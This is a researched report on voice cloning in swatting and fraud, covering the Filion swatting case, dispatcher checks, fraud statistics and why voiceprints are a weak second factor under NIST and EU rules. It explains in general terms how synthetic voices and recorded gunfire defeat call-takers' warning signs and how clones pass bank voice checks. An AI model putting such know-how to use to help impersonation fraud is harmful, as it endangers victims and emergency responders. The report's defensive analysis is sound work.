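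After Vice published its article, Torswats deleted the recordings and said he would stop for at least a month. Prosecutors later identified him as Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), lists "Torswats" among six aliases and attributes more than 375 hoax and threat calls to him between August 2022 and January 2024. Police had arrested him in January 2024 over a threat to commit a mass shooting at a religious institution in Florida.

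Filion pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats, each with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of 'Swatting' Calls*. In February 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He made two of the four calls in May 2023, soon after announcing his break.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced To 48 Months For Nationwide Swatting Spree* does not mention synthetic speech. Making the threat would have been the same crime in Filion's own voice. In another of the four calls, he posed as a real senior federal officer, gave the officer's home address and said he had killed his own mother. The dispatcher presumably did not know what the officer sounded like, so even this call did not require a cloned voice.

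### A voice that imitates nobody

A bank's software can compare a caller with a stored voiceprint, and a clerk remembers how the boss speaks. An emergency call-taker usually has neither a voiceprint nor a memory of the caller's voice. The artificial voice conceals the swatter's identity and lets one person sound like several. ABC News quotes Don Maue of Duquesne University as saying that advances in AI have made such voices increasingly believable.

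The costs of a mistake are also reversed. Suppose p is the probability that a call is genuine, L the harm of wrongly refusing it, and H the harm of wrongly acting on it. Acting does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L)

If a bank would lose £8,000 by paying a fraudster, and delaying a genuine payment causes the customer £20 worth of inconvenience, the bank should pay only when it is more than 99.75% sure the caller is genuine. If ignoring a real shooting is 100 times as bad as sending officers to a hoax, the call-taker should send them whenever there is more than about a 1% chance the report is true. These numbers are invented, but they show why a call-taker who is 95% sure a call is a hoax still sends the police.

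*Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a poster for 911 centres from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells call-takers to treat any incoming call as legitimate until proven otherwise. In Bookman's report, Trey Forgety of the National Emergency Number Association gave the same rule and said that Americans made about 600,000 calls to 911 a day.

At that volume, the best detector Hong and colleagues tested would wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine callers a day, even at its lowest error rate. Correctly detecting a synthetic voice would not prove a hoax either, because someone who cannot speak may use speech software to call for help.

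Sending armed officers to a false report is dangerous too. Vice notes at least one case in which police killed an unsuspecting occupant. Filion boasted online that he could usually get officers to drag families out of their homes, handcuff them and search for bodies. How officers behave on arrival depends partly on what the call-taker tells them, so a call-taker who is not sure enough to refuse a call may still make the response safer by passing on the doubt.

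### What emergency centres report

The widest recent evidence comes from a survey by APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group that the equipment maker Motorola Solutions set up. Of the 766 respondents surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026, 641 (84%) reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year, according to the Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). Of these, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Another 65 had none, and 60 could not say because their centres did not track swatting.

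The respondents to the survey in APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* were 766 professionals, several of whom may work in the same emergency centre. The report sometimes treats each response as a centre, but its results do not show that swatters hit 84% of American centres. Staff who have dealt with a swatting call are also more likely to answer a survey about it. On the other hand, centres often log these calls as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines", which hides some of them.

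The figure for synthetic speech is harder to interpret. The report refers to 262 "instances" in which call-takers met AI-generated voices. The neighbouring figures count respondents, of whom 549 named caller-ID spoofing as a barrier to verification and 466 named internet phone services. If 262 is also a count of respondents, about a third of respondents had met an artificial voice. If it is a count of calls, it represents at most about one in seven incidents, because the answers imply at least 1,821 incidents, assuming that no two respondents reported the same ones.

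Call-takers made these judgements by ear, from a robotic tone, flat delivery or unusual phrasing. A person reading from a script can also sound flat, so some of the 262 may have been human. Good synthetic voices would have gone unnoticed. The number could therefore be too high or too low. The survey describes a case from March 2026 in which an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to detonate a bomb.

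The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers recorded background sound more dangerous than the artificial voice. Some swatters play gunfire or screaming behind the caller, which makes it much harder for the call-taker to stay sceptical. The group also reports that swatting services charge an average of $50 to $75, the same two prices that Torswats advertised in 2023. Hoaxes were already cheap, and better voice software does not seem to have made them noticeably cheaper.

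The survey reports limited or absent training at many agencies, and no written procedure for swatting at a "significant number", but gives no percentages for either. *Defending ECCs Against Swatting*, Bixler's summary of APCO's conference session on the findings in August 2026, repeats the point without adding numbers. Call-takers with dedicated training reported more confidence in spotting inconsistencies, but the survey did not test whether they caught more hoaxes, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among Ivory's listeners.

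Centres also share little of what they learn. 598 respondents report incidents to local investigators, but only 152 notify the FBI. A swatter can therefore use the same number in five neighbouring counties before anyone connects the calls. An artificial voice might help to link them, since Vice noticed that the voice Torswats used sounded very consistent across recordings. It would be a weak clue alone, because anyone with the same software can choose the same voice.

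### What call-takers check

On 4 August 2026 the FBI updated its public notice on swatting. Its warning signs include a call to a non-emergency line, a number that appears as all zeros or nines, a story that changes when someone repeats a question, mispronounced local names, and a caller who is too calm or seems to be reading. The FBI advises people to weigh these signs together. The notice does not mention AI or synthetic speech, although a better synthetic voice could remove several of the signs.

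CISA advises call-takers to ask callers their full name, where they are calling from, why they did not dial 911, and why there is no background noise. Repeating the questions may expose contradictions. The Public Safety Threat Alliance advises pressing for minute physical details of the place, because a swatter who has researched an address online may know the street and the owner's name but not which way the front door opens.

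These checks vary in how well they hold up against artificial sound:

| Sign or check | Can artificial sound defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Foreign or disguised accent | Yes |
| Caller too calm for the story | Yes, with an expressive voice |
| No background noise | Yes, with recorded gunfire or screams |
| Caller seems to be reading | Partly, though typed replies can also sound scripted |
| Mispronounced local names | Partly, since software can get them wrong too |
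| Vague or changing details | No |
| Call arrives on a non-emergency line | No |
| Nobody else reports the incident | No, though a gang could place several calls |
| Staff at the location see nothing wrong | No |

The checks in the lower half of the table are more dependable, but each has gaps. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) says that hoax callers use the non-emergency line because internet callers cannot dial 911 directly. Yet the Dubuque police spokesman described the Hempstead calls as calls "to 911", so a call on the emergency line can still be a hoax. A lone report of a shooting in a crowded school is suspicious, but a call-taker would expect only one report when a woman is hiding from her husband at home. Private homes are the most frequent targets, according to the survey.

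Ringing the location is the most direct check, and the New Mexico department recommends it. Ringing back the number on the screen does little good, because the swatter may have spoofed it or may be using a throwaway internet number. A call to the school office on a number already on file reaches someone the swatter does not control. But the office may not yet know about a real shooting elsewhere in the building, and the call may go unanswered during one. The Public Safety Threat Alliance therefore wants centres to agree on contacts with schools and companies in advance.

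CISA also recommends a code word for people whom swatters are likely to target. The emergency call centre records the word in its dispatch system with the person's contact details, and changes it regularly. This improves on the family safe word in one way, because a trained call-taker can read the word on a screen instead of having to remember it in a panic. The person at the address still has to remember it, possibly with armed officers outside.

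APCO International's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* adds that call-takers should alert a supervisor, who can make these enquiries while the call-taker keeps talking. Responders can set off before the checks are finished. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, advises that the safest response to a doubtful call is often to send responders and tell them what seems wrong, so that they arrive knowing that the people inside may have no idea why the police have come.

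## How many attacks and how much money: what the figures show

Leaks and company statements revealed the frauds at Fideuram and Arup, but they don't show how common such frauds are. The most detailed counts come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports of online crime from the public. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) referred to artificial intelligence, with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of the total). IC3 did not track AI in 2023 or 2024, so these figures cannot show a trend.

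### Where the $893 million went

Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud. The table compares AI-related losses for six types of crime with the total losses IC3 recorded for each type.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
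| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier in a message and tricks a company into making a payment. The FBI includes requests made in a cloned voice in this category.

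The FBI's tables give no separate figure for voice deepfakes. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and in that category the FBI describes videos with the faces and voices of celebrities and software that writes thousands of different conversations. A fake celebrity endorsement may well contain synthetic speech, but fraudsters use it to advertise a scheme, not to approve a payment.

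A caller is most likely to pose as a particular person in business email compromise, confidence fraud and government impersonation. These three crime types account for $56 million, or 6% of the AI-related losses, and some of that money was lost through emails and chat messages. Losses to voice fraud could still exceed $56 million, because the crime-type tables cover only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. The other 8,868, with losses of about $95 million, have no listed type and may include some voice fraud.

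The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. If each victim lost $15,000, as Sharon Brightwell did, that would be about 330 victims. The FBI does not say whether the total covers only cases involving AI. If it covers every distress scam, cloned voices account for only part of it.

The average loss in the AI-related complaints is about $40,000, roughly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Investment fraud explains most of the difference. AI-related investment fraud complaints average $145,000. Outside investment fraud, the average is $14,500 for AI-related complaints and about $13,100 for all complaints.

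People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in complaints that mention AI, which is 39% of the AI-related total. They also lost 37% of all the money reported to IC3, so AI fraud does not seem to affect them much more heavily than other online crime. Distress scams account for little of the $352 million, since they took about $5 million from people of all ages. Readers could easily think otherwise because AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives the $352 million figure in a passage that names cloned "family in distress" calls as an example of AI fraud.

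### What a mention of AI proves

IC3 applies its AI label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" but mostly have only the complainant's account.

This rule misses victims who never suspected a clone. Listeners in Barrington's study usually mistook a clone for the real speaker, so victims may report an ordinary impostor. The FBI likewise believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved.

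The rule also includes people who blame AI without evidence. After years of news about cloned voices, someone who sent money to a caller posing as a relative can easily blame AI, which is less embarrassing than admitting that a stranger fooled them by crying on the phone. Someone who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme would also meet the definition, even if the criminals used no AI, because of what the scheme claimed to sell.

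The $893 million could be too low, because some cases go unreported or unnoticed, or too high, because some mentions of AI in the complaints are mistaken or irrelevant. Nobody has published an audit of the complaints that would show which effect is larger, so the description of the figure as "a floor, not a ceiling" by SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, is a guess.

A few large cases can also move the totals. The 135 business email compromise complaints that mention AI have an average loss of $224,000, or about $30 million in total. If Fideuram had been an American bank, the €95 million it sent out in three days would have more than quadrupled that total.

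### Britain

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, collects its figures from its members, not from victims. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. The report sorts the losses by type of fraud and by payment channel, and has no category for AI or synthetic voice. Two of its categories still give an upper limit for fraud involving voice.

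In telephone banking fraud, a criminal gets into a customer's account by phone and moves money out. Frauds that used a cloned voice to pass a bank's voiceprint check would usually be counted here. Losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, and cases fell by 22% to 2,904, both the lowest on record. UK Finance credits voice biometric software and the declining use of telephone banking. Declining use could explain the fall in cases, but not the drop in the average loss per case from about £4,500 to £2,700. If clones had been defeating voice checks on a large scale, these losses should have risen.

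The other category is CEO fraud, where someone posing as a senior executive gets a company to pay. Members recorded 197 cases in 2025, the fewest ever, with losses of £5.6 million. UK Finance describes this fraud as mainly an email crime, so cloned voices probably account for only part of it. Even if every case had involved a cloned voice, such calls would account for less than 0.5% of the £1.28 billion.

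These limits apply only to money leaving British accounts. Arup is a British firm, but its loss of $25 million (about £20 million) exceeds the £11.9 million of CEO fraud that UK Finance recorded for all of 2024. The payments presumably went unrecorded in Britain because Arup's employee made them in Hong Kong. The figures set no comparable limit on scams that use a relative's cloned voice, because none of UK Finance's descriptions of its eight scam types mentions a caller posing as a family member.

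Commentators have nevertheless drawn conclusions about AI that the British figures don't support. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes losses of over £576 million to criminals' use of AI. That sum is UK Finance's total for every kind of authorised push payment fraud, where the victim is tricked into making the payment, and it includes £118 million that people paid for goods and services that never arrived. Software wrote the entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. An expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK likewise claimed that the UK Finance report had shown people being scammed by cloned voices, although the report gives no count of such cases.

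### Singapore and other official records

Singapore's police also classify scams by the story the scammer tells. Their ten main types include investment scams, "fake friend call" scams and impersonation of government officials, and none is defined by the technology used. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 to 37,308, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$913.1 million. Cases fell by a further 14.4% in the first half of 2026, according to the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

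The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports, however, that scams by false officials rose from 1,504 cases to 3,363, and losses from S$151.3 million to S$242.9 million. In nine out of ten cases, the callers posed as local officials or bank staff. Synthetic speech could have helped with some of these calls, for example by hiding an accent, but the gangs had little need to clone a particular official's voice because few victims would recognise it. Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, reports one case that did involve deepfakes, in which a man lost S$4.9 million to people he believed were government officials.

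The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints separately from the FBI, classifies impostors by who they claimed to be, such as a business, a government agency or a relative. For investment scams in 2025, AARP cites FTC figures of $7.9 billion in reported losses, while the FBI's figure is $8.6 billion. The two cannot be added, because a victim can report the same loss to both. Hong Kong's police count "telephone deception", which covers both human and synthetic callers. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that voice cloning enables new kinds of fraud, but did not count cases. Of these bodies, only the FBI labels cases involving AI, and its label does not separate voice from text, images or video.

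### Deloitte's $40 billion

The most widely repeated forecast comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte scored how exposed each of the 26 types of fraud that IC3 tracks is to generative AI, then used past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists to assign growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions.

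Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is almost as large as the $12.5 billion that IC3 recorded in losses from all internet crime in 2023, so it does not measure AI fraud alone. News coverage often left this out. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency site, described "fraud from generative AI" rising from $12.3 billion, which would mean that AI was behind nearly all the internet crime losses reported that year. It also gave Deloitte's base case as $30 billion, so the well-known $40 billion figure presumably comes from the aggressive case.

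Deloitte's forecast has so far been close to the total losses from all internet crime. Its stated growth rate of 32% a year gives $21.4 billion for 2025, and IC3 recorded $20.9 billion. But complaints that mention AI made up only $0.9 billion of that. Losses had also grown faster before Deloitte made its forecast, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year, and cheap generative AI was available for only the last part of that period. So total losses could reach $40 billion without AI being the main cause.

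Deloitte's separate forecast for email fraud is more relevant to cloned executives, but it has been much less accurate so far. Under its aggressive assumptions, email fraud using generative AI would alone cost about $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses reported to IC3 from all business email compromise rose only from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025. To meet the forecast, they would have to almost quadruple in two years, and every case would have to involve AI.

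Deloitte advises banks on fraud and, in the article that contains the forecast, urges them to hire, train and invest. In a later, less dramatic forecast, based on 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, Deloitte expects losses from authorised push payment fraud to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, about 16% a year.

### Percentage rises and surveys of firms

Deloitte also repeated a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023. The Wall Street Journal had attributed the claim to Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. A 700% rise could be from one incident to eight or from 1,000 to 8,000. Firms like Sumsub mainly check faces and documents when customers open accounts, so the figure is poor evidence about phone calls.

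Pindrop, which sells synthetic-speech detectors to call centres, announced in 2025 that deepfake attempts had risen by more than 1,300% in the previous year, from an average of one a month to seven a day. The second change is a rise of about 21,000%, so the two figures cannot describe the same quantity. Pindrop also counts whatever its detector flags, including false alarms, so its count will rise if the detector becomes more sensitive or covers more calls, even if criminals make no more attempts.

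In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch, which sells software that looks for suspicious behaviour during banking sessions, reports a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions with over 100 million accounts. The figure covers scams of every kind, and BioCatch does not define an attempt or say how many there were. Over the same year, the authorised fraud cases that UK Finance counted, all of which involved a loss, rose by 7%. Both figures could be right if banks stopped more of the attempts, or if BioCatch's software got better at detecting them.

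Surveys of firms produce the most alarming percentages. In a 2025 survey of 302 security leaders by Gartner, which sells research to companies, 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the past year. One crude voicemail is enough to put a firm in that group, and the question also covered attacks on automated systems, such as face or voice checks. The figure depends, too, on someone deciding that the voice or image was fake, usually without forensic analysis.

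Medius, which sells software for paying invoices, surveyed 1,533 finance professionals in the United States and Britain in 2024 and reported that deepfake scams had targeted 53% of businesses and that 43% had fallen victim. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so 43% would mean roughly 600,000 victims. If Medius meant 43% of the businesses targeted, the number would still be above 300,000. Yet UK Finance's members recorded only about 9,700 CEO and invoice frauds against business accounts from 2020 to 2024, with or without AI. Even allowing for unreported cases and a sample with too many larger firms, the survey cannot represent British businesses in general. Some respondents may have counted any convincing fake email as a deepfake.

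### How often a call is synthetic

Calculating an attack rate requires the number of attacks and the number of calls, and only bank phone lines provide anything close to both. HSBC UK's 2019 figures of 17,000 fraudulent calls and 8.75 million voice verifications give a rate of about one fraudulent call for every 515 verifications. Goldstein and Sattar's more recent figure is one call in 750. Both rates include fraud of every kind, so the rate of synthetic calls to banks is very probably below one in 500.

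Going lower requires a guess about how many fraudulent callers use synthetic speech. AI comes up in about 0.5% of complaints to the FBI about business email compromise and 2.7% of those about confidence and romance fraud, which gives a rough guide. Victims don't notice some voice clones, so the table also includes a share of 10%. The last column uses the 0.83% error rate of the best detector that Hong and colleagues tested.

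| Share of fraudulent calls that are synthetic | Synthetic calls, if 1 call in 750 is fraudulent | False alarms per fake caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 750 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 7,500 | 63 |
| 2.7% | 1 in 28,000 | about 230 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 150,000 | about 1,260 |

The rates in the lower three rows are all believable, and they differ by a factor of 20. The true rate could be lower than the one in the bottom row, because the banks that have commented report no thefts by this route.

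Successful fraud is rarer than attempted fraud. Britain had 2,904 cases of telephone banking fraud in 2025. That would be about one for every 3,000 calls if all its banks together had taken only as many calls that year as HSBC UK verified by voice in 2019. They must have taken far more, so the actual rate was lower.

No range can be given for calls to company staff and families, because nobody counts either the calls or the fraud attempts. The survey of emergency call-takers has the same gap, since it did not record how many calls they handled. UK Finance counts a case only if money was lost, so a record like its own would leave out the attempts on Ferrari, WPP and LastPass, where nobody paid.

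## Why a voice is a weak second factor

Banks have reported few thefts with cloned voices, but that number depends on which methods of theft criminals currently find easiest. A second factor has to stop a criminal who does attack it after getting past the first. A voice is poorly suited to this because a thief can copy it cheaply and use the copy from anywhere.

### What a thief can copy and use

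A voice is not a secret, because people reveal it whenever they speak in a video, a meeting or a voicemail greeting. Anyone can also photograph a face or lift fingerprints from an object, as Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the current edition of NIST's authentication rules. But to use a copied fingerprint, a thief normally has to steal the victim's phone and press a physical replica onto its sensor. A thief with a cloned voice needs only a phone line and can call from any country.

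A customer cannot replace a leaked voice. A bank can cancel a card, reset a password or post a new code device within days, but the customer will sound much the same for decades. The leak also affects every institution that identifies the customer by voice, whereas a customer can limit the damage from a leaked password by using a different one at each. Banks ask for similar phrases, so a clone made to fool one needs little change to fool another.

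Some systems store biometric data in a scrambled form that the bank can cancel and reissue. Temoshok and colleagues consider these systems too scarce to rely on. Such systems would protect customers if someone stole the bank's database, but they do little against a voice clone made from a holiday video, because the reissued voiceprint would describe the same voice.

BIO-key, which sells biometric software, disputed this reasoning in its comments on NIST's draft, calling revocation a "red-herring" and arguing that biometric data are measurements of a public person, which need not be secret to be useful. The argument holds where the checker can tell that the trait belongs to the person present. A border officer can compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, even though anyone could have photographed that face, because the officer sees the traveller. On an ordinary call, the bank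 receives only sound from a microphone it does not control, and needs a detector to judge whether a person or a loudspeaker produced it.

Even a genuine voice doesn't show what the customer has agreed to pay. Goldstein and Sattar report that some fraudsters now coach victims in real time during calls. A customer persuaded by a fraudster to move savings to a "safe account" will pass the voice check, and even a perfect clone detector would find nothing wrong. Tying the approval to the exact amount and payee takes a further step, called transaction binding.

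In a fraudulent call, the bank usually hears the voice over a line that the fraudster controls. The caller supplies the account number, the password and the voice, so the bank has no independent check on the customer's identity. The fraudster may also have collected all three in one earlier conversation. In Britain, callers posing as "lifestyle survey" researchers already gather financial details and a voice recording together.

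| | Password | Code from a device | Fingerprint read by the customer's phone | Voice on a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger copy it from public sources? | Rarely, except from data leaks | No | Sometimes, from objects | Often |
| Can the bank replace it? | Yes | Yes | It can replace the key in the phone, but not the finger | No |
| Can a distant thief use a copy? | Yes | Only by tricking the customer again for each code | Rarely, without the phone | Yes |
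| Does it identify the payment? | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |

### The same sum with and without clones

A bank that asks for both a password and a voice loses an account when both fail:

chance of losing the account = chance of a stolen password × chance that a thief with the password passes the voice check

Suppose criminals obtain the password in 5% of their attempts, and the bank's voice-matching software has a false match rate of 0.01%. If the criminals speak in their own voices, they get into five accounts per million attempts (0.05 × 0.0001). If they all use clones that pass 56% of the time, they get into 28,000 per million (0.05 × 0.56). The clones reduce the share of criminals with the password whom the voice check stops from 99.99% to 44%.

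The result depends on how many thieves make a clone and on whether the bank also runs an anti-spoofing detector. The last two rows of the table use the lowest and highest error rates that Hong and colleagues measured for their best detector on Mandarin speech without added noise.

| Situation | Thieves with the password who pass | Accounts lost per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No voice check | 100% | 50,000 |
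| No thief uses a clone | 0.01% | 5 |
| 1% of thieves use clones | 0.57% | 285 |
| 10% of thieves use clones | 5.6% | about 2,800 |
| All thieves use clones | 56% | 28,000 |
| All use clones, and a detector misses 24.84% of them | 13.9% | about 7,000 |
| All use clones, and a detector misses 0.83% of them | 0.46% | about 230 |

If more than about one in 5,600 thieves uses a voice clone, most of the thieves who get past the voice check will be using one. So even if a bank has an excellent false match rate and very few attackers use clones, those few can still be responsible for most of its stolen accounts.

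The 5% is invented. The 56% comes from Hong's laboratory test of one cloning system, and a thief with a short, noisy recording would probably do worse. The calculation also assumes that each thief tries only once and that someone who has stolen a password can find a recording of its owner, which is doubtful for a gang that buys passwords in bulk. It treats the detector's mistakes as unrelated to the matching software's, although a clone good enough to fool one may be more likely to fool the other. These assumptions could change the answer several-fold, but that is small compared with the 5,600-fold gap between five and 28,000.

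The calculation favours the banks because it treats the voice as a true second factor, checked in addition to a password. HSBC customers who enrolled no longer had to give letters from their telephone password, so a thief would not need to steal it. If clones passed 56% of the time, 560,000 of every million attempts on such a line would succeed, provided the thief had the account number and any other details the line asked for.

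### What NIST rules out

In the 2025 edition of its guidelines, NIST added a rule that was not in the 2017 edition: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Other biometrics are still allowed, but only together with a physical authenticator, something the customer has. For example, a fingerprint might unlock a secret key inside a phone, which the phone then uses to authenticate to the service. The false match rate must be no higher than one in 10,000 for every demographic group, and the service must always offer an option that uses no biometrics.

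Temoshok and colleagues do not explain the sentence that bans voice, but their reasons for limiting biometrics in general apply closely to voice. They write that the false match rate does not account for people who actively impersonate the customer, which is the gap shown by the calculation above. A biometric comparison also gives only a probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Their other reasons are that biometric traits are not secrets, that few systems can cancel and replace them, and that storing them centrally puts privacy at risk.

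Even without the ban, a telephone voiceprint would have difficulty meeting two other NIST provisions. When a central computer does the matching, as on a bank's phone line, the service must first authenticate the sensor or device that captures the sample, and must receive the sample over a protected connection. An ordinary call from any handset meets neither condition. NIST also recommends that fewer than 7% of deliberate impersonation attacks should succeed. The August 2024 draft had set that limit at 15%, according to a comment by FaceTec, a face-recognition company that wanted zero. The least successful clones in the tests by Hong and colleagues passed 43% of the time, though NIST's figure is for a different kind of test, so the two are only roughly comparable. Even a system that just met the 7% limit would lose 3,500 accounts per million attempts in the calculation above.

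NIST wrote these rules for people who log in to US government systems, apart from national security systems. Private organisations may adopt or ignore them, so a bank that relies on voiceprints breaks no NIST rule. The ban on voiceprints probably changed little inside government either. EPIC and ACLU (2023), two American civil liberties groups, had urged NIST to steer agencies away from voiceprints, but they acknowledged that most federal identity checks did not use them. Their main example was the immigration agency ICE, which checks the voices of migrants who report in under its alternatives to detention.

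The two groups also expected an arms race between biometric checks and AI imitations, in which each new countermeasure makes the service harder for honest people to use. This argument applies to banks. Asking callers to whisper or cup a hand over the mouth, as Mittal and colleagues propose, is one such countermeasure.

### Codes sent by phone

NIST still lets a service phone or text a one-time code to a customer. The code shows that the customer controls a particular phone number, regardless of who reads it out or how they sound. But the telephone network is the only way of delivering codes that NIST classes as "restricted". A service that uses it must assess and accept the risk, tell customers about it, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for when phone codes are no longer acceptable. It should also look for signs that the number has recently moved to another SIM card or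 carrier, since criminals do this to receive a victim's codes.

Impostors can exploit codes sent by phone as well as voices. NIST does not count any code that a person copies by hand as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can ask the victim for it and pass it on. But the code works only once and expires within ten minutes, whereas a cloned voice works until the bank changes its system.

### Voice in European payment law

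A password combined with a voice match fails NIST's test but can in principle pass the EU's. The EU's 2015 payment services directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. This means at least two elements from the categories of knowledge (something you know), possession (something you have) and inherence (something you are). The elements must be independent, so that breaking one does not weaken the other. In a June 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's detailed banking standards, listed voice recognition among the possible inherence elements.

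The EBA's list does not approve every voice system, and it dates from before convincing clones were cheap to make. The technical standards under the directive require a very low probability that the software will accept an unauthorised person. A system that accepts about half of clones would struggle to meet that requirement, even if the list allows voice. The directive's preamble also excludes payments ordered by telephone from this level of protection, so the rule may not cover some of the calls where voice matters most.

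The new Payment Services Regulation will replace the current rules. Its agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in the spring, requires banks to apply strong authentication to any remote action that may carry a risk of fraud. The EBA will draft new technical standards and could use them to reconsider voice. According to Binar's summary, banks will still need two elements but may take both from the inherence category. This could make voice authentication weaker, because a bank might pair a voice with a face, and a fraudster could copy both from a single video interview. Much would then depend on how strictly supervisors judged whether the two were independent.

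None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to hold its second reading (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The regulation will mostly apply from 21 months after the accompanying directive enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). PwC Legal, in *EU's new payments framework* (2026), expects most of the technical standards within 12 to 18 months. If the texts took effect in February 2027, banks would have to follow the new rules from November 2028. Until then, the 2015 directive and the EBA's opinion continue to apply.

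### American supervisors and Sam Altman

US bank supervisors have not banned voiceprints nationally. Their joint guidance, issued by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council in August 2021, describes a single factor as inadequate for high-risk customers and transactions. It asks for multi-factor authentication or controls of similar strength, but lets banks choose the factors. New York's Department of Financial Services went further in October 2024, advising the firms it supervises to consider avoiding authentication by text message, voice or video, and to use methods that a deepfake cannot imitate, such as physical security keys. This advice covered how to meet existing rules and created no new ones.

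In 2023 Senator Brown, who had already questioned six large banks, joined three other senators in asking the federal consumer finance regulator to put guardrails on banks' use of voice. They requested no specific action, according to Biometric Update's *US pols worried about voice cloning*. *To Do* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called on regulators to ban banks from relying solely on voice, which would still let them use it alongside something else. ABA Banking Journal (2024), which the American Bankers Association publishes, reported that voice had gained a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics.

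The most widely reported warning was Altman's at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. He said that no bank should move large sums on the basis of a voiceprint and a challenge phrase, which agrees with Hong's measurements and with NIST's ban. His further claim, that AI had defeated most current ways of authenticating people apart from passwords, goes too far. Cloning software cannot produce the code on a customer's device or copy the secret key in a phone, while fraudsters routinely get passwords by asking for them. Altman also had business interests in the subject, since OpenAI had built a cloning tool and he co-founded the company behind World, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human. Those interests do not make his point about voiceprints wrong, and OpenAI had already urged banks to phase out voice authentication in March 2024.

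### The case for keeping voice checks

The best argument for voice is that, on its own, it is probably stronger than the security questions it replaced. A criminal who has bought the answers to security questions passes almost every time. Without a clone, the same criminal would pass a telephone voice check about once in 500 tries by ID R&D's estimate, and even the clones in Hong's tests failed between 17% and 57% of the time. Returning to the old checks would not satisfy NIST either. NIST tells services not to prompt users for security questions when they choose a password, and to ask for the whole password instead of selected characters, which HSBC used to request. But a voice and a security question are each a single factor, and neither is a good basis for releasing a large payment.

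Another advantage of software over a human listener is that its owner can measure its errors. iProov, another biometrics company, told NIST that people are poor judges of their own bias, whereas developers can test a biometric system for bias and reduce it. Ivory's listeners felt almost as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, which supports the first claim. The second claim holds only if the tests include cloned voices, which the false match rate that suppliers usually quote does not cover.

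Voice checks also save banks money by shortening calls, but that saving doesn't account for the customer's risk. Temoshok and colleagues make a similar point about phone codes, where the customer may bear part of the extra risk without understanding or being able to control it.

Some customers depend on the telephone. Patnaik, co-founder of the security firm SecurEyes, wrote in a sponsored article for the journal Central Banking in 2023 that voice banking helps people who struggle with computers or mobile devices. Patnaik also advised banks to add other authentication methods to protect against voice cloning. A customer can give instructions by voice and prove their identity another way. For example, NIST allows a service to call a landline and read out a code, which requires neither a smartphone nor good eyesight. For a customer with failing memory or hearing, though, even this may be harder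 than simply talking, and a voice check that runs during the conversation requires no extra step. But voice checks exclude people who cannot speak and may reject those whose speech has changed after an illness.

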